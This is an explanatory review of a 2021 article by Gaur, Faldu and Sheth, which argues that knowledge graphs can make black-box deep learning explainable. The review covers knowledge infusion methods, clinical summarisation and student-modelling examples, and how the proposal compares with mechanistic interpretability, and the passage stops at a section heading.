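# Amit Sheth on knowledge graphs for explaining black-box deep learning systems

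## What does the article argue?

In *Semantics of the Black-Box*, Gaur, Faldu and Sheth (2020) argue that building knowledge graphs into deep learning systems makes them easier to interpret and explain. A knowledge graph stores human knowledge as labelled links between concepts. Deep learning trains neural networks, which are large stacks of simple calculations, on examples until they perform a task well. The resulting systems can translate, diagnose and answer questions, but nobody wrote down the steps they follow, and inspecting one reveals mostly numbers. Researchers call such a system a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but can't follow the computation in between. *IEEE Internet Computing* accepted the article in October 2020 and published it in its first issue of 2021.

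Manas Gaur was then a PhD student at the University of South Carolina's Artificial Intelligence Institute, where Amit Sheth was founding director. Keyur Faldu was chief data scientist at Embibe, an education technology company. Sheth came to the subject from research on the semantic web, which labels online data so that software can work with its meaning, and he holds an early patent on commercial uses of the semantic web. In *Blending Deep Learning with Knowledge*, an interview with de Oliveira Pereira (2019), Sheth gave six reasons for adding knowledge to deep learning. One was the ability to trace information and so explain a model. Others included needing less data and reducing bias.

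### Black boxes and knowledge graphs

A language model starts by turning each word, or piece of a word, into an embedding: a list of numbers that stands for it, so that words with similar meanings lie close together. A layer of the network takes the list it receives, *h*, and computes a new one, roughly

*h′ = f(Wh + b)*

where *W* and *b* hold numbers that training has fixed, and *f* is a simple function such as "replace every negative value with zero". The next layer does the same to *h′*, and so on up to the output. The lists in between are the network's hidden representations.

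Each step in a deep network's computation is ordinary arithmetic, but the network is hard to understand because there are so many steps and none of the numbers is labelled. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and uses some ten billion operations to classify one picture. Printing all of them would give a complete account of what the network did, but almost nobody would understand it better after reading them.

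In a knowledge graph, by contrast, a person can read every entry. A tiny one about mood disorders might hold four links:

- manic episode → is a feature of → bipolar disorder
- manic episode → rules out → major depression
- insomnia → is a symptom of → major depression
- bipolar disorder → is a kind of → mood disorder

If a program used this graph to reject a diagnosis of depression, someone checking its work could see why by following the link from "manic episode". Real graphs have many thousands of links. Gaur and colleagues mention ConceptNet, which covers everyday relations, and SNOMED-CT, a hierarchy of clinical terms.

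### From word patterns to missing concepts

Gaur and colleagues begin with two questions they put to an unnamed text-generating model of the time. In the easy case, a person wonders how many alcoholics are relapsing under the lockdowns. Asked whether the person has an addiction, the model answered yes. In the harder case, a person complains that others insisted on a diagnosis of depression "even though manic episodes aren't characteristic to depression". Asked whether the person suffers from depression, the model again answered yes, but Gaur and colleagues give the correct answer as no.

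One would expect both answers from a system that matches "alcoholics" with addiction and "depression" with depression. But the first writer never mentions having an addiction, so even the "trivial" yes is doubtful. The second writer states the relevant medical fact, so the model's error may come from misreading the sentence rather than from a lack of psychiatric information. These are also single cases, with no count of how often the model was wrong.

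The argument starts from how language models learn. BERT, RoBERTa and T5, the leading models of 2020, were trained to predict hidden parts of huge amounts of unlabelled text. This teaches them distributional semantics, the part of a word's meaning that can be inferred from the words that usually appear around it. "Mania" and "depression" appear in similar texts, so their embeddings tend to be close together, even though a psychiatrist would distinguish between them.

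Gaur and colleagues infer from this that the models will miss domain knowledge, especially where the text doesn't express it in statistically strong patterns. They argue that further training on a small labelled dataset (fine-tuning) won't fill the gap, because a small dataset can't contain a whole field's knowledge either. They grant that fine-tuning works when the new data resembles the old and the task is fairly simple. They cite tests using CheckList, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, as further evidence of shallow learning, because highly rated language models failed on test sentences written from simple linguistic rules. They also report unpredictable answers to questions containing "or", such as whether someone feels nervous or anxious or on edge.

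The case for explanation rests on the claim that if a model never learned the domain's concepts, its inner layers don't hold them, so an explanation has no such concepts to draw on. Highlighting the words the network weighted most heavily, such as "manic", doesn't tell a clinician why they mattered. The authors therefore call prior knowledge "a necessary condition for explaining the predictions" and conclude that someone has to add it, whether at the input or deep inside the layers.

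"Necessary" is a strong word for what Sheth and his co-authors have shown. Experiments could test whether a hidden layer encodes the difference between mania and depression, but the article reports none. They note that other researchers had probed the layers of such models and found grammatical patterns that nobody had put in by hand. They leave open how much knowledge of meaning the models acquire, but a few lines later they write as though it were very little.

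### What counts as an explanation

Gaur and colleagues distinguish explainability from interpretability, which many researchers treat as synonyms. Explainability is the ability to say in human terms why a system made a prediction. Interpretability is the ability to discern how the system works internally and what it has learned. Explanations will usually be in ordinary language, while interpretations may be statistics or concepts from a graph. They add that every explainable system must be interpretable, but the reverse doesn't hold.

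Gilpin and colleagues had made nearly the same claim two years earlier. Half of it is easy to accept, since an engineer may work out what a group of neurons responds to and still have nothing useful to tell a patient. The other half, that explaining a network requires understanding its mechanism, holds only if an explanation must be true of the network. Otherwise, a second program could learn to write convincing reasons for the network's outputs without access to its insides, and people would understand those reasons without understanding the mechanism any better.

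The article asks that explanations be both plausible and faithful. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person, and faithful if it matches what actually produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) had set out this distinction in April of the same year. It illustrates why the distinction matters with a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and the model's supposed reasons. Reasons that persuade the judge but played no part in the forecast may be the worst outcome. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human raters can't measure faithfulness, since anyone able to tell whether an explanation fits the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

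Gaur and colleagues define faithfulness more loosely, as how well an explanation "correlates" with the model's decision making, and offer no way to measure it. Their two references for the definitions are a patent application for an adaptive learning system and a paper on classifying remote-sensing images.

They also picture an explanation as a chain of answers to "why?" that ends when nobody needs to ask again. In the harder example, a system that gets it right would answer no because the writer seems to have had manic episodes. Those count against depression because a manic episode rules out major depression and points to bipolar disorder. It rules out major depression because psychiatrists define the two conditions that way, and most people would stop asking there.

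A knowledge graph is very good at supplying such a chain. But Gilpin and colleagues, who describe explanation in the same terms, distinguish the question "why?" from "why should?", and most of the chain above answers the second. It shows a clinician why "no" is the right answer. Someone who wants to know why this network output "no" also needs evidence that the network used the link about manic episodes.

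The article gives seven reasons for wanting explainability and interpretability. Engineers could trace and verify the information behind a decision in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, keep up with facts that change over time, and uncover bias. They could also prevent errors in unintuitive cases, make sure that small changes to an input don't upset the output, and spot outliers once a graph has enriched the data. Researchers could gain new knowledge and check that a model is using what its builders gave it. The article acknowledges that this list mixes the need for explanations with the benefits of adding a graph. A model could be stable under small changes, for example, without explaining anything. The article also makes a simpler, practical argument that clinicians routinely prefer a method they can understand to a better one that nobody can explain (it cites no survey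 for this), and that teachers get more from learning where a student is weak than from a predicted score.

They close with five questions that, in their view, existing explanation methods can't answer:

- Can the model find varied relationships in a text?
- Can it reliably sort the things a text mentions into an established classification?
- Can it answer questions in a way that is trustworthy and transparent?
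- Can anyone measure how reasonable and meaningful an answer is?
- How much context does the model need to answer precisely?

A model could be excellent at finding relationships and sorting things and still be a black box. Measuring how reasonable an answer is comes closer to the subject of the article, which calls for benchmark datasets to assess the quality of explanations.

The article is an overview and a statement of position. In the abstract, Gaur and colleagues say they will discuss how added knowledge "makes a fundamental difference" to explainability. They support this with worked illustrations from earlier research, much of it their own, on summarising clinical interviews and predicting students' scores. They do not run a controlled test comparing how faithful the same network's explanations are with and without a graph.

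### How the premise about missing knowledge has aged

The claim that text-trained models don't learn domain knowledge was reasonable in 2020, but later results have weakened it more than any other part of the argument. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026) nearly repeated the article's harder example on a larger scale. A trained actor played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia. The researchers gave the transcripts to ten language models and showed the videos to 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers. Models and clinicians rated 100 symptoms as present, absent or impossible to assess, and three experts set the reference answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 agreed with the experts on 72% of items, compared with 68% for the average clinician. The gap was wider on the mania interview,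 76% against 68%, but none of the differences on individual interviews was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The same study offers a rough test of the article's remedy. Lenz and colleagues tested every model with and without the official symptom definitions in the prompt. If missing knowledge were the main obstacle, the definitions should have helped considerably, but average accuracy fell from 63% to 61%. The two best models gained two points, several others lost more than that, and one of the weakest, GPT-OSS-20B, rose from 40% to 54%. Putting definitions in a prompt is very different from building a graph into a model's layers, and three acted interviews are a small sample, but the better models seem to have had most of this knowledge already.

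Results for older and smaller models are mixed. *Depression subtype classification from social media posts*, a 2026 comparison, covers a task close to the article's example, which is telling bipolar disorder, major depression and other conditions apart in online posts. Llama-3-8B, a small model given only a prompt with a few examples, recognised 53% of the posts about major depression and labelled far too many other posts as bipolar. RoBERTa, one of the models Gaur and colleagues had in mind, recognised 97% after fine-tuning. That figure should be read with some caution, because RoBERTa was also almost perfect on postpartum and psychotic depression, which suggests that it relied partly on telltale words in the posts.

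The results are more striking in general medicine. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) announced MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates language models as a simulated panel of doctors. It chooses questions for the patient, orders tests, and revises its hypotheses as results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) says the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard published cases, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. The comparison did not include specialists, who would normally handle such cases.

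Сизов reports that much of the improvement comes from stronger underlying language models, with the coordination adding a further gain. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the work, put that gain at an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies. This matters for the article's premise because it means the models had already acquired most of the medical knowledge through training, the route that Gaur and colleagues thought would fall short.

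Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations and records. Only two of the 29 studies on screening and diagnosis in *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a systematic review from August 2026, followed patients forward in time. This is a reason to be careful about using these models in clinics, but it does little to support the idea that they lack the knowledge.

The article's second claim is that a network can't show people how it uses what it knows. A correct diagnosis is not evidence for or against this claim. The 2026 results do make it hard to maintain that the inner layers hold no domain concepts at all, since the network must somehow represent the difference between mania and depression if its ratings keep coming out right. But it may not do so in a form that a person could read. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*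 (2026), a thesis on the subject, still describes checking that an explanation is faithful as an open problem, because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly and the indirect tests rest on different assumptions.

Today's models also produce plausible explanations on request without a graph. In the study by Lenz and colleagues, GPT-5.1 wrote a short justification for its symptom ratings. The 72% score covers only the ratings, and a rating can be right for reasons other than those given in its justification.

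## How would a knowledge graph be built into a neural network?

Building a knowledge graph into a neural network requires turning the graph's links into numbers and deciding where in the network to put them. Sheth and his collaborators call this knowledge infusion, and they classify it as shallow, semi-deep or deep depending on how closely the knowledge mixes with the network's computation.

### Three levels of infusion

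*Shades of Knowledge-Infused Learning for Enhancing Deep Learning* (2019) introduced the levels as a continuum. It described shallow infusion as well studied, semi-deep infusion as in progress and deep infusion as a new paradigm. A year later, Gaur and colleagues named all three levels but defined only shallow and deep. Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues, who are outside Sheth's group, give clearer definitions in *A Review of Some Techniques for Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge* (2021).

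In shallow infusion, the knowledge goes into the word embeddings and the rest of the network works as before. Gaur and colleagues give the example of a study that searched news coverage during COVID-19 for articles about depression and drug abuse. Labelling millions of articles by hand was impractical, so the researchers added concepts from the Drug Abuse Ontology, a structured vocabulary of drug-related terms, to BERT's vocabulary.

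Semi-deep infusion uses the knowledge to constrain what the network learns or to guide its attention, which sets how much weight each part of the input gets. Dash and colleagues describe a network that reads a patient's health record one medical event at a time. For each event, it looks up the surrounding part of a medical graph, with links such as "causes" and "is caused by", and computes an attention score from it, so the graph influences every prediction.

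In deep infusion, different layers receive knowledge at different levels of abstraction. For example, a layer that responds to single symptoms might receive links about insomnia, and a later layer might receive the broad classes of mood disorder.

The boundaries between these kinds of infusion are unclear. Dash and colleagues count a system called KRISP as shallow although it adds its knowledge at the network's output. In their education example, Gaur and colleagues describe shallow infusion as using knowledge at the start of the pipeline and deep infusion as using it at every layer.

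### Deep infusion step by step

Kursuncu, Gaur and Sheth (2020) give the most detailed account of deep infusion in their position paper *Knowledge Infused Learning (K-IL)*. They sketch the method for an LSTM, a type of network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it.

The first step is to choose a relevant part of the graph. General graphs such as DBpedia can hold over a million entities and close to a billion relationships, and most of them would only add noise to a diagnosis. The second step turns this subgraph into a single list of numbers:

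*K_e = Σ [C_i, C_j] ⊗ D_ij*

Here *C_i* and *C_j* are a pair of related concepts, *D_ij* measures the distance between them in the graph, and the sum runs over all relevant pairs. The formula has no term for the kind of link. In the small graph of mood disorders, "manic episode" is a feature of bipolar disorder but rules out major depression, and distance can't represent that difference. Kursuncu and colleagues mention existing tools, such as TransE, that could replace this first attempt.

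Next comes the knowledge-aware loss, a number that training tries to make small. It compares the last hidden layer, *h_T*, with the graph:

*K-LF = min D_KL(h_T ‖ K_e), subject to D_KL(h_T ‖ K_e) < D_KL(h_T−1 ‖ K_e)*

*D_KL* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of proportions is from another and equals zero when they match. The condition after the comma requires the last layer to be closer to the graph than the layer before it.

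The last step adjusts the layer. After each round of ordinary training, the method mixes the graph's numbers into the layer, corrects a set of weights *W_hk* in the direction that reduces the loss, and multiplies the two:

*h_T ← σ(W_hk(h_T ⊕ K_e) + b_hk)*

*W_hk ← W_hk − η_k ∇K-LF*

*M_T = h_T ⊙ W_hk*

In these formulas, ⊕ merges the two lists, σ maps each result into a fixed range, *b_hk* is a learned offset, η_k sets the size of the correction, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The network then predicts from *M_T* instead of the original layer.

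Kursuncu and colleagues also want the subgraph to grow. When the network makes errors, a separate procedure would search the full graph around the concepts involved, collect what the subgraph lacks (*D_kg*) and fit it to the existing subgraph (*S_kg*) by finding a mapping *W* that minimises

*‖S_kg − W D_kg‖² − α‖W S_kg − D_kg‖²*

where α is a positive constant and the double bars stand for the overall size of a table of numbers. They leave open how far from each concept the search should go.

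A small invented case shows what the loss measures. Suppose that the subgraph gives three concepts, low mood, insomnia and loss of appetite, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose also that an engineer has a readout, a function that translates the hidden layer into weights on the same concepts, and that it gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The divergence from subgraph to readout is

*0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.092*

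in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The divergence isn't symmetric, and the formula from Kursuncu and colleagues puts the layer first, which gives

*0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.085*

Either way, the engineer learns that the layer and the graph differ somewhat, and the number is more useful when compared with another layer's. If the previous layer's readout was 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, its divergence is 0.197, so the last layer has moved towards the graph and meets the condition. To find where the last layer and the graph still differ, the engineer has to look at the separate weights, which show too much emphasis on low mood. The total divergence can't show this, because a readout of 0.32, 0.48 and 0.20, with too much emphasis on insomnia instead, has almost the same divergence, 0.083.

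The engineer also can't tell from the number whether the layer or the graph is wrong. If a patient talks mostly about low mood and mentions sleep once, 0.7 may describe that patient better than 0.5. And even if a layer resembles the graph, the rest of the network may not use that resemblance, a problem discussed in a later section.

The example also leaves out some difficulties in the method. Hidden layers and embeddings usually contain negative numbers and don't add up to one, so they aren't proportions, and Kursuncu and colleagues don't explain how to convert them. The positions in *K_e* don't each correspond to a concept either, so someone would have to build and check the readout as an extra component. Oddly, the printed algorithm repeats the adjustment only while the last layer is closer to the graph than the previous layer by more than a set margin. If the last layer had drifted away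 from the graph, the adjustment wouldn't run at all, although it would seem most necessary then.

The paper doesn't test any of this experimentally. Kursuncu and colleagues call it an initial approach, and the results they cite come from shallow infusion. They report that added knowledge cut the false alarm rate from 13% to 2.5% in one earlier study, which matched Reddit posts to psychiatric diagnoses, but later in the same paper they put the reduction at 30%. In *Deep Knowledge-Infused Learning*, a chapter of their textbook, Gaur and Sheth (2026) still define deep infusion in almost the same words as the 2021 article and offer a "theoretical background" for achieving it.

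### The transformer version

The group built and tested a version with new definitions in *Knowledge-Infused Self Attention Transformers* (Roy, Zi and colleagues, 2023). This version uses transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's chatbots. A transformer is a stack of similar blocks. Each has hidden representations for the words and an attention matrix, a table that sets how strongly each word draws on every other word.

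Roy and colleagues took ready-made embeddings of two general graphs, ConceptNet and WordNet, and summed them to get one vector *k* per word. They then changed the network by simple addition:

*h′ = h + k* for the representations, and *A′ = A + C* for the attention matrix, where *C_ij = k_i · k_j*

The last product is large when two words have similar graph vectors. In this version, shallow infusion adds *k* to the representations in the first block. Semi-deep infusion also changes the first block's attention matrix, and deep infusion makes both changes in every block.

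These definitions leave out much of what "deep" meant in the earlier papers. Every block gets the same vectors, so abstract knowledge isn't matched to later layers, and the definitions include neither a chosen subgraph nor a knowledge-aware loss. *C_ij* measures only similarity, so the kind of link is lost again. "Mania" and "depression" could easily score high, which was the original complaint about embeddings learned from text.

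The team tested the method on tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. XLNet, the best of the five models they tried, had these accuracies:

| Task | Plain | Shallow | Semi-deep | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 74.8% | 76.1% | 80.2% | 80.9% |
| Do a question and a statement fit together? (QNLI) | 84.2% | 89.9% | 90.5% | 92.3% |
| Does a sentence follow, given its pronouns? (WNLI) | 79.9% | 80.5% | 90.5% | 90.9% |
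| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 72.3% | 75.3% | 82.1% | 88.5% |
| Does one text imply another? (RTE) | 83.6% | 85.1% | 90.3% | 90.4% |

Accuracy was higher with more infusion on every task, but going from semi-deep to deep made a large difference only on MNLI. Roy and colleagues warn that such gains can come from extra parameters or accidental patterns in the data. They add a measure that combines task accuracy with how well the graph embeddings predict missing links, which checks the quality of the embeddings but doesn't show that the transformer relies on their content. A run with a scrambled graph would have been a better control, but they don't report one. They also don't test explanations, so the table is evidence only about performance.

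### Summarising clinical interviews

The healthcare example in the 2021 article is KiAS (knowledge-infused abstractive summarization), which Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues (2021) describe in full in *Knowledge-Infused Abstractive Summarization of Clinical Diagnostic Interviews*. KiAS condenses interviews averaging 58 statements into about seven sentences so that a clinician can prepare a follow-up more quickly. The interviews come from a research collection in which people talk about their mental health to Ellie, an animated interviewer controlled by a human operator. The team used 184 of the 189 interviews and left out the rest because of faulty recordings or transcripts.

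A summariser that counts words will miss a lot in such conversations, because someone may say "nobody likes me" only once or answer a question several turns after hearing it. KiAS therefore relies on a lexicon of phrases for the nine symptoms in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. The lexicon draws on medical knowledge bases, including SNOMED-CT, and on web dictionaries.

KiAS first uses the lexicon to remove exchanges unrelated to mental health, such as where the patient grew up. It then turns each remaining exchange into a sentence of the form "participant was asked X, participant said Y". KiAS also uses the lexicon to adjust ConceptNet embeddings so that clinically related words move closer together. For example, the similarity between "feeling" and "lethargic" rises from 0.39 to 0.86.

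The system then takes up to seven exchanges at a time and joins their words into a network in which each path is a possible summary sentence. It scores each path for informativeness, based on how well connected its words are, and for linguistic quality, which is higher when the words are close to the lexicon. It then picks the path with the best combined score using integer linear programming, an optimisation method that either includes or excludes each option, subject to written constraints and with a preference for short sentences. For example, an exchange about a past diagnosis of depression scored 0.25 and 0.1 and was included in a summary, while an exchange consisting of "uh huh" and "pretty easy" was left out with scores of 0.08 and 0.04.

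Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues compared KiAS with three baselines. The extractive baseline copies whole sentences that contain frequent words. The abstractive baseline uses the same kind of optimisation as KiAS but without the lexicon, and the third applies the abstractive method to extracted sentences.

| Method | Contextual similarity | Thematic overlap | Word pairs recovered (ROUGE-2 recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
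| KiAS | 0.689 | about 40% | 10.7% |
| Extractive | 0.672 | 32.8% | 4.2% |
| Abstractive | 0.676 | 31.5% | 4.1% |
| Abstractive over extractive | 0.669 | 26.7% | 2.3% |

The lead in contextual similarity is small, because scores varied between patients with a standard deviation of about 0.08 or 0.09. The other two columns look much better, but all three have the same weakness. Nobody had written reference summaries of these interviews, so the researchers used transcripts filtered with the PHQ-9 lexicon, which KiAS also uses to choose its words. The similarity measure also uses embeddings adjusted with the same lexicon. A system built around the lexicon should do well on such a test whether or not its summaries are more useful to a clinician.

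The clinicians' ratings are better evidence, and they show a smaller advantage. Four psychiatrists read 25 of the interviews and rated the summaries from KiAS and the plain abstractive method. All four counted more meaningful responses in the KiAS summaries (57 to 76, against 52 to 72 for the plain method). Two counted more good questions with a clear context in the KiAS summaries, and two counted more in the plain ones. They estimated that KiAS could cut follow-up time by up to 46%, but the study didn't measure it. The rubric had no separate score for factual accuracy.

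KiAS can reasonably be called interpretable, because someone can read the lexicon, the scores and the constraints and work out why a sentence was included in the summary. But it is an optimiser whose builders wrote most of its logic by hand, and it doesn't explain a black-box deep network. According to the 2021 article, KiAS also matched answers to questions much better than BERT, based on one 12-minute conversation. The full study tested no transformers, which Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues list as a limitation.

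### The patient who answered "No"

In one interview, Ellie asked whether the patient had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and the patient answered "No". Ellie also asked whether the patient had seen a professional about an anxiety disorder, and the patient answered "hmm recently". The KiAS summary gave "hmm recently" as the answer to the PTSD question.

The mistake came from the added knowledge. SNOMED-CT lists PTSD as a kind of anxiety disorder. When the researchers flattened that hierarchy into the lexicon, the two became near-synonyms, and KiAS treated answers about one as answers about the other. But under this classification, many people with an anxiety disorder don't have PTSD, even though everyone with PTSD has an anxiety disorder. Also, one question asked about a diagnosis and the other about a visit.

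*Semantics of the Black-Box* presents this case as a strength. Its caption says that KiAS recognises that the two conditions are similar and associates the responses "interchangeably". In the full study, Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues concede that the result "could be a limitation of the summarizer" and add that clinicians are meant to check the summaries.

The case supports part of the argument for knowledge graphs. An engineer can trace the error to one link and correct how the system uses it, which would be much harder if the error were spread across millions of learned weights. But the clinician sees a summary that is wrong about a diagnosis, with no sign of the error. An explanation based on the graph, that PTSD is a kind of anxiety disorder, would make the wrong answer more convincing.

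### Tracing a student's mistake

The article's other example is predicting exam scores. A student gets a question on projectile motion wrong. Using the student's record and an academic knowledge graph that lists what each topic depends on, the system traces the error to quadratic equations, a topic from the previous grade. This makes sense because finding when a ball lands usually means solving a quadratic equation. The system would also label some errors as careless or as the result of spending too long on a question. The student might equally have misunderstood gravity, and because the article reports no experiment on any of this, it's unclear how often the traced topic would be the real cause.

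*Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a related idea. Knowledge tracing means predicting from a student's past answers whether the next one will be right. The paper's model combines a neural network with simple teaching rules: two correct answers in a row count as evidence that a student has mastered a skill, and three wrong answers count as evidence against it. During training, the model learns how much weight to give each rule.

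They used 21,471 answers from 167 Estonian sixth-graders in mathematics and tested the model on 30 students left out of training. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, reached 0.90, compared with at most 0.80 for an ordinary network. With a tenth of the training data, it scored between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on how much of each student's history it was given. Its predictions also moved in the wrong direction (for instance, upwards after a wrong answer) less often, but still in 36% to 41% of cases.

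Hooshyar and colleagues can split each prediction into three contributions: the neural network, the mastery rules, and an average of the student's earlier work on the same skill or quiz. Their model is closer than KiAS to what Sheth and his co-authors want, because the rules are part of the computation that produces the prediction. But the neural contribution is still a set of unlabelled numbers. The average was more active than either mastery rule, and the comparison model without rules seems to have lacked the average too, so some of the improvement may come from tracking the student's earlier work rather than from knowledge about teaching. The model has no graph of prerequisites, so it doesn't test the step from projectile motion back to quadratic equations either.

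## How does the proposal differ from mainstream interpretability research?

Most interpretability researchers take an already trained model and try to work out what it does, without adding anything to it. Gaur and colleagues summarise this work in a table of about two dozen methods, sorted by whether they examine the input, the hidden representations, the attention weights, or particular neurons and layers.

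### The methods the article finds insufficient

Input attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP score each part of the input by its effect on the output. LIME varies the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a weighted sum that approximates the network near that input. SHAP averages the effect of adding each part over every order in which the parts could be added.

Suppose a network estimates the chance of depression at 0.2 when a post contains neither "manic" nor "depression", 0.8 with only "depression", 0.3 with only "manic", and 0.6 with both. Adding "manic" first raises the output by 0.1, and adding it second lowers the output by 0.2, so its SHAP score is the average, −0.05. "Depression" gets 0.45 by the same method. The scores add up to 0.4, the full change from 0.2 to 0.6. A clinician can see from these scores that "manic" counted slightly against the diagnosis,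 but they don't explain why it did.

Attention analysis examines a network's attention weights. A heat map of the same post might show a high weight on "manic". Gaur and colleagues grant that this gives "a certain degree of interpretability". But the weight could be equally high whether the network treated the word as evidence for depression or against it.

Probes test what a layer encodes. A researcher collects a layer's hidden representations for several hundred posts, labels each post "mania" or "depression", and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the representation. If the classifier also labels new posts correctly, the layer holds information that separates the two conditions, though the rest of the network may not use it.

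Gaur and colleagues write in the table's caption that all these methods are "not sufficient" for high-stakes problems such as mental healthcare and education. They say this because the methods return importance scores and rearranged lists of numbers, not answers in terms a clinician or teacher would use. That fairly describes the SHAP scores above. But the article asserts that the methods are insufficient without applying any of them to a clinical or educational task to see where they fail. Its own education example relies on these methods to trace an explanation back to the student's answers.

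A later paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), gives a different reason to distrust these methods. Attribution, probing and several newer techniques can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. Explanations that take their vocabulary from a knowledge graph would need the same test.

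### Looking for concepts instead of adding them

Knowledge infusion puts concepts that people have chosen into a model, while mechanistic interpretability looks for the concepts and computations that a trained model already has. An engineer who adds SNOMED-CT to a network knows what the concepts mean but has to show that the network uses them, whereas a mechanistic researcher can measure what the network uses but has to find out what it means.

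The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller-purpose network that rewrites a hidden representation in more readable units. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form:

*z = f(W_e h + b_e)*

*ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d)*

Here *h* is the hidden representation, *z* is a much longer list, and *ĥ* is an approximation of *h* rebuilt from *z*. The matrices *W* and offsets *b* are learned, and *f* and *g* are simple functions. Training pushes *ĥ* to match *h* closely while keeping nearly all of *z* at zero, so each representation has to be rebuilt from a few active entries. Researchers call the entries of *z* features and name each one by reading the texts that activate it most. The original model stays unchanged.

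Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a related tool with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, where they work. They traced how features influenced one another as the model produced an answer and drew the result as an attribution graph. In one case, they described to the model a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, pain in the upper right abdomen and raised liver enzymes, and asked for one further symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances.

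The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active inside the model. Pregnancy features contributed most to this activity, followed by blood pressure features. The preeclampsia features in turn increased the activity of features for its other symptoms, including visual problems. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active, but more weakly. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

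An attribution graph looks much like a knowledge graph, with labelled concepts joined by links. In a medical knowledge graph, a link between pregnancy and preeclampsia records a fact about patients, whereas in an attribution graph it records that one group of features increased the activation of another while the model processed a particular prompt. Researchers can test a link in an attribution graph by intervening on the model, as Lindsey and colleagues did, and the link may accurately describe the model even when the medical claim is false.

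The method often fails, though. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they recovered only a small fraction of the mechanism. When one prompt described a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. The graph had features for both heart failure and acute coronary syndrome, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against the other.

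### Do the inner layers hold domain knowledge?

Gaur and colleagues wrote that the inner layers of models trained on text "would not represent specific domain knowledge". The preeclampsia case is a counterexample, but it is one prompt that the researchers selected because the method worked on it. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues give broader evidence in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026). Like Sheth's group, they start with a classification that medical experts maintain, but they use it only to label what a model already contains.

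They sorted 8,617 hospital discharge summaries by main diagnosis into the 17 broad chapters of ICD-9, a standard list of diseases. They then ran the summaries through 11 open models and searched for features that were more active for one chapter than for the rest. The best single features reached an AUC (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. A probe that used the whole layer did only somewhat better, at 0.90 to 0.93 for ten of the models.

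These features did more than match disease names. A bare label such as "acute myocardial infarction" activated only two or three of a chapter's ten best features in the Qwen models, and a full summary from a neighbouring chapter activated fewer than one on average. These results are directly relevant to the article's complaint about word patterns.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether the models use these concepts by strengthening the correct chapter's pattern in the hidden representation while a model chose among the 17 chapters. The probability of the correct answer rose by four to eight percentage points in the Qwen family. It rose by only 0.1 to 1.9 points in the Gemma models, and for two of them the effect couldn't be distinguished from zero. In one medical Gemma model, random patterns of the same size did slightly better than the real one.

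The effect also varied greatly by layer. In one Qwen model, the intervention moved the answer more than ten times as far at the most effective layer as at others where the concept was about equally easy to detect. The knowledge-aware loss in deep infusion would not capture this difference.

The article's claim no longer holds as a general statement about language models. Three of the Qwen models are base versions, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so the concepts don't depend on that training. The study didn't include BERT, RoBERTa or T5, and the claim may have been closer to the truth for them. The study also can't settle the article's example, because ICD-9 puts bipolar disorder and major depression in the same chapter.

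The design of deep infusion also depends on where a model holds knowledge, because the method assumes that abstract concepts belong in later layers. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, a study of five models, found that Llama 3.3-70B processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues detected their disease chapters almost equally well at every depth their tools covered. Neither result supports a simple progression from symptoms in early layers to disease classes in late ones, although neither study tested for one directly.

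Some researchers now work in the opposite direction, building knowledge graphs from a model's features. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) discards features that track things like punctuation and formatting, and links the rest into a map of how the model organises a subject. Before adding knowledge to the model, an expert could compare this map with a published medical graph to find out what the model lacks.

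### The return to single neurons

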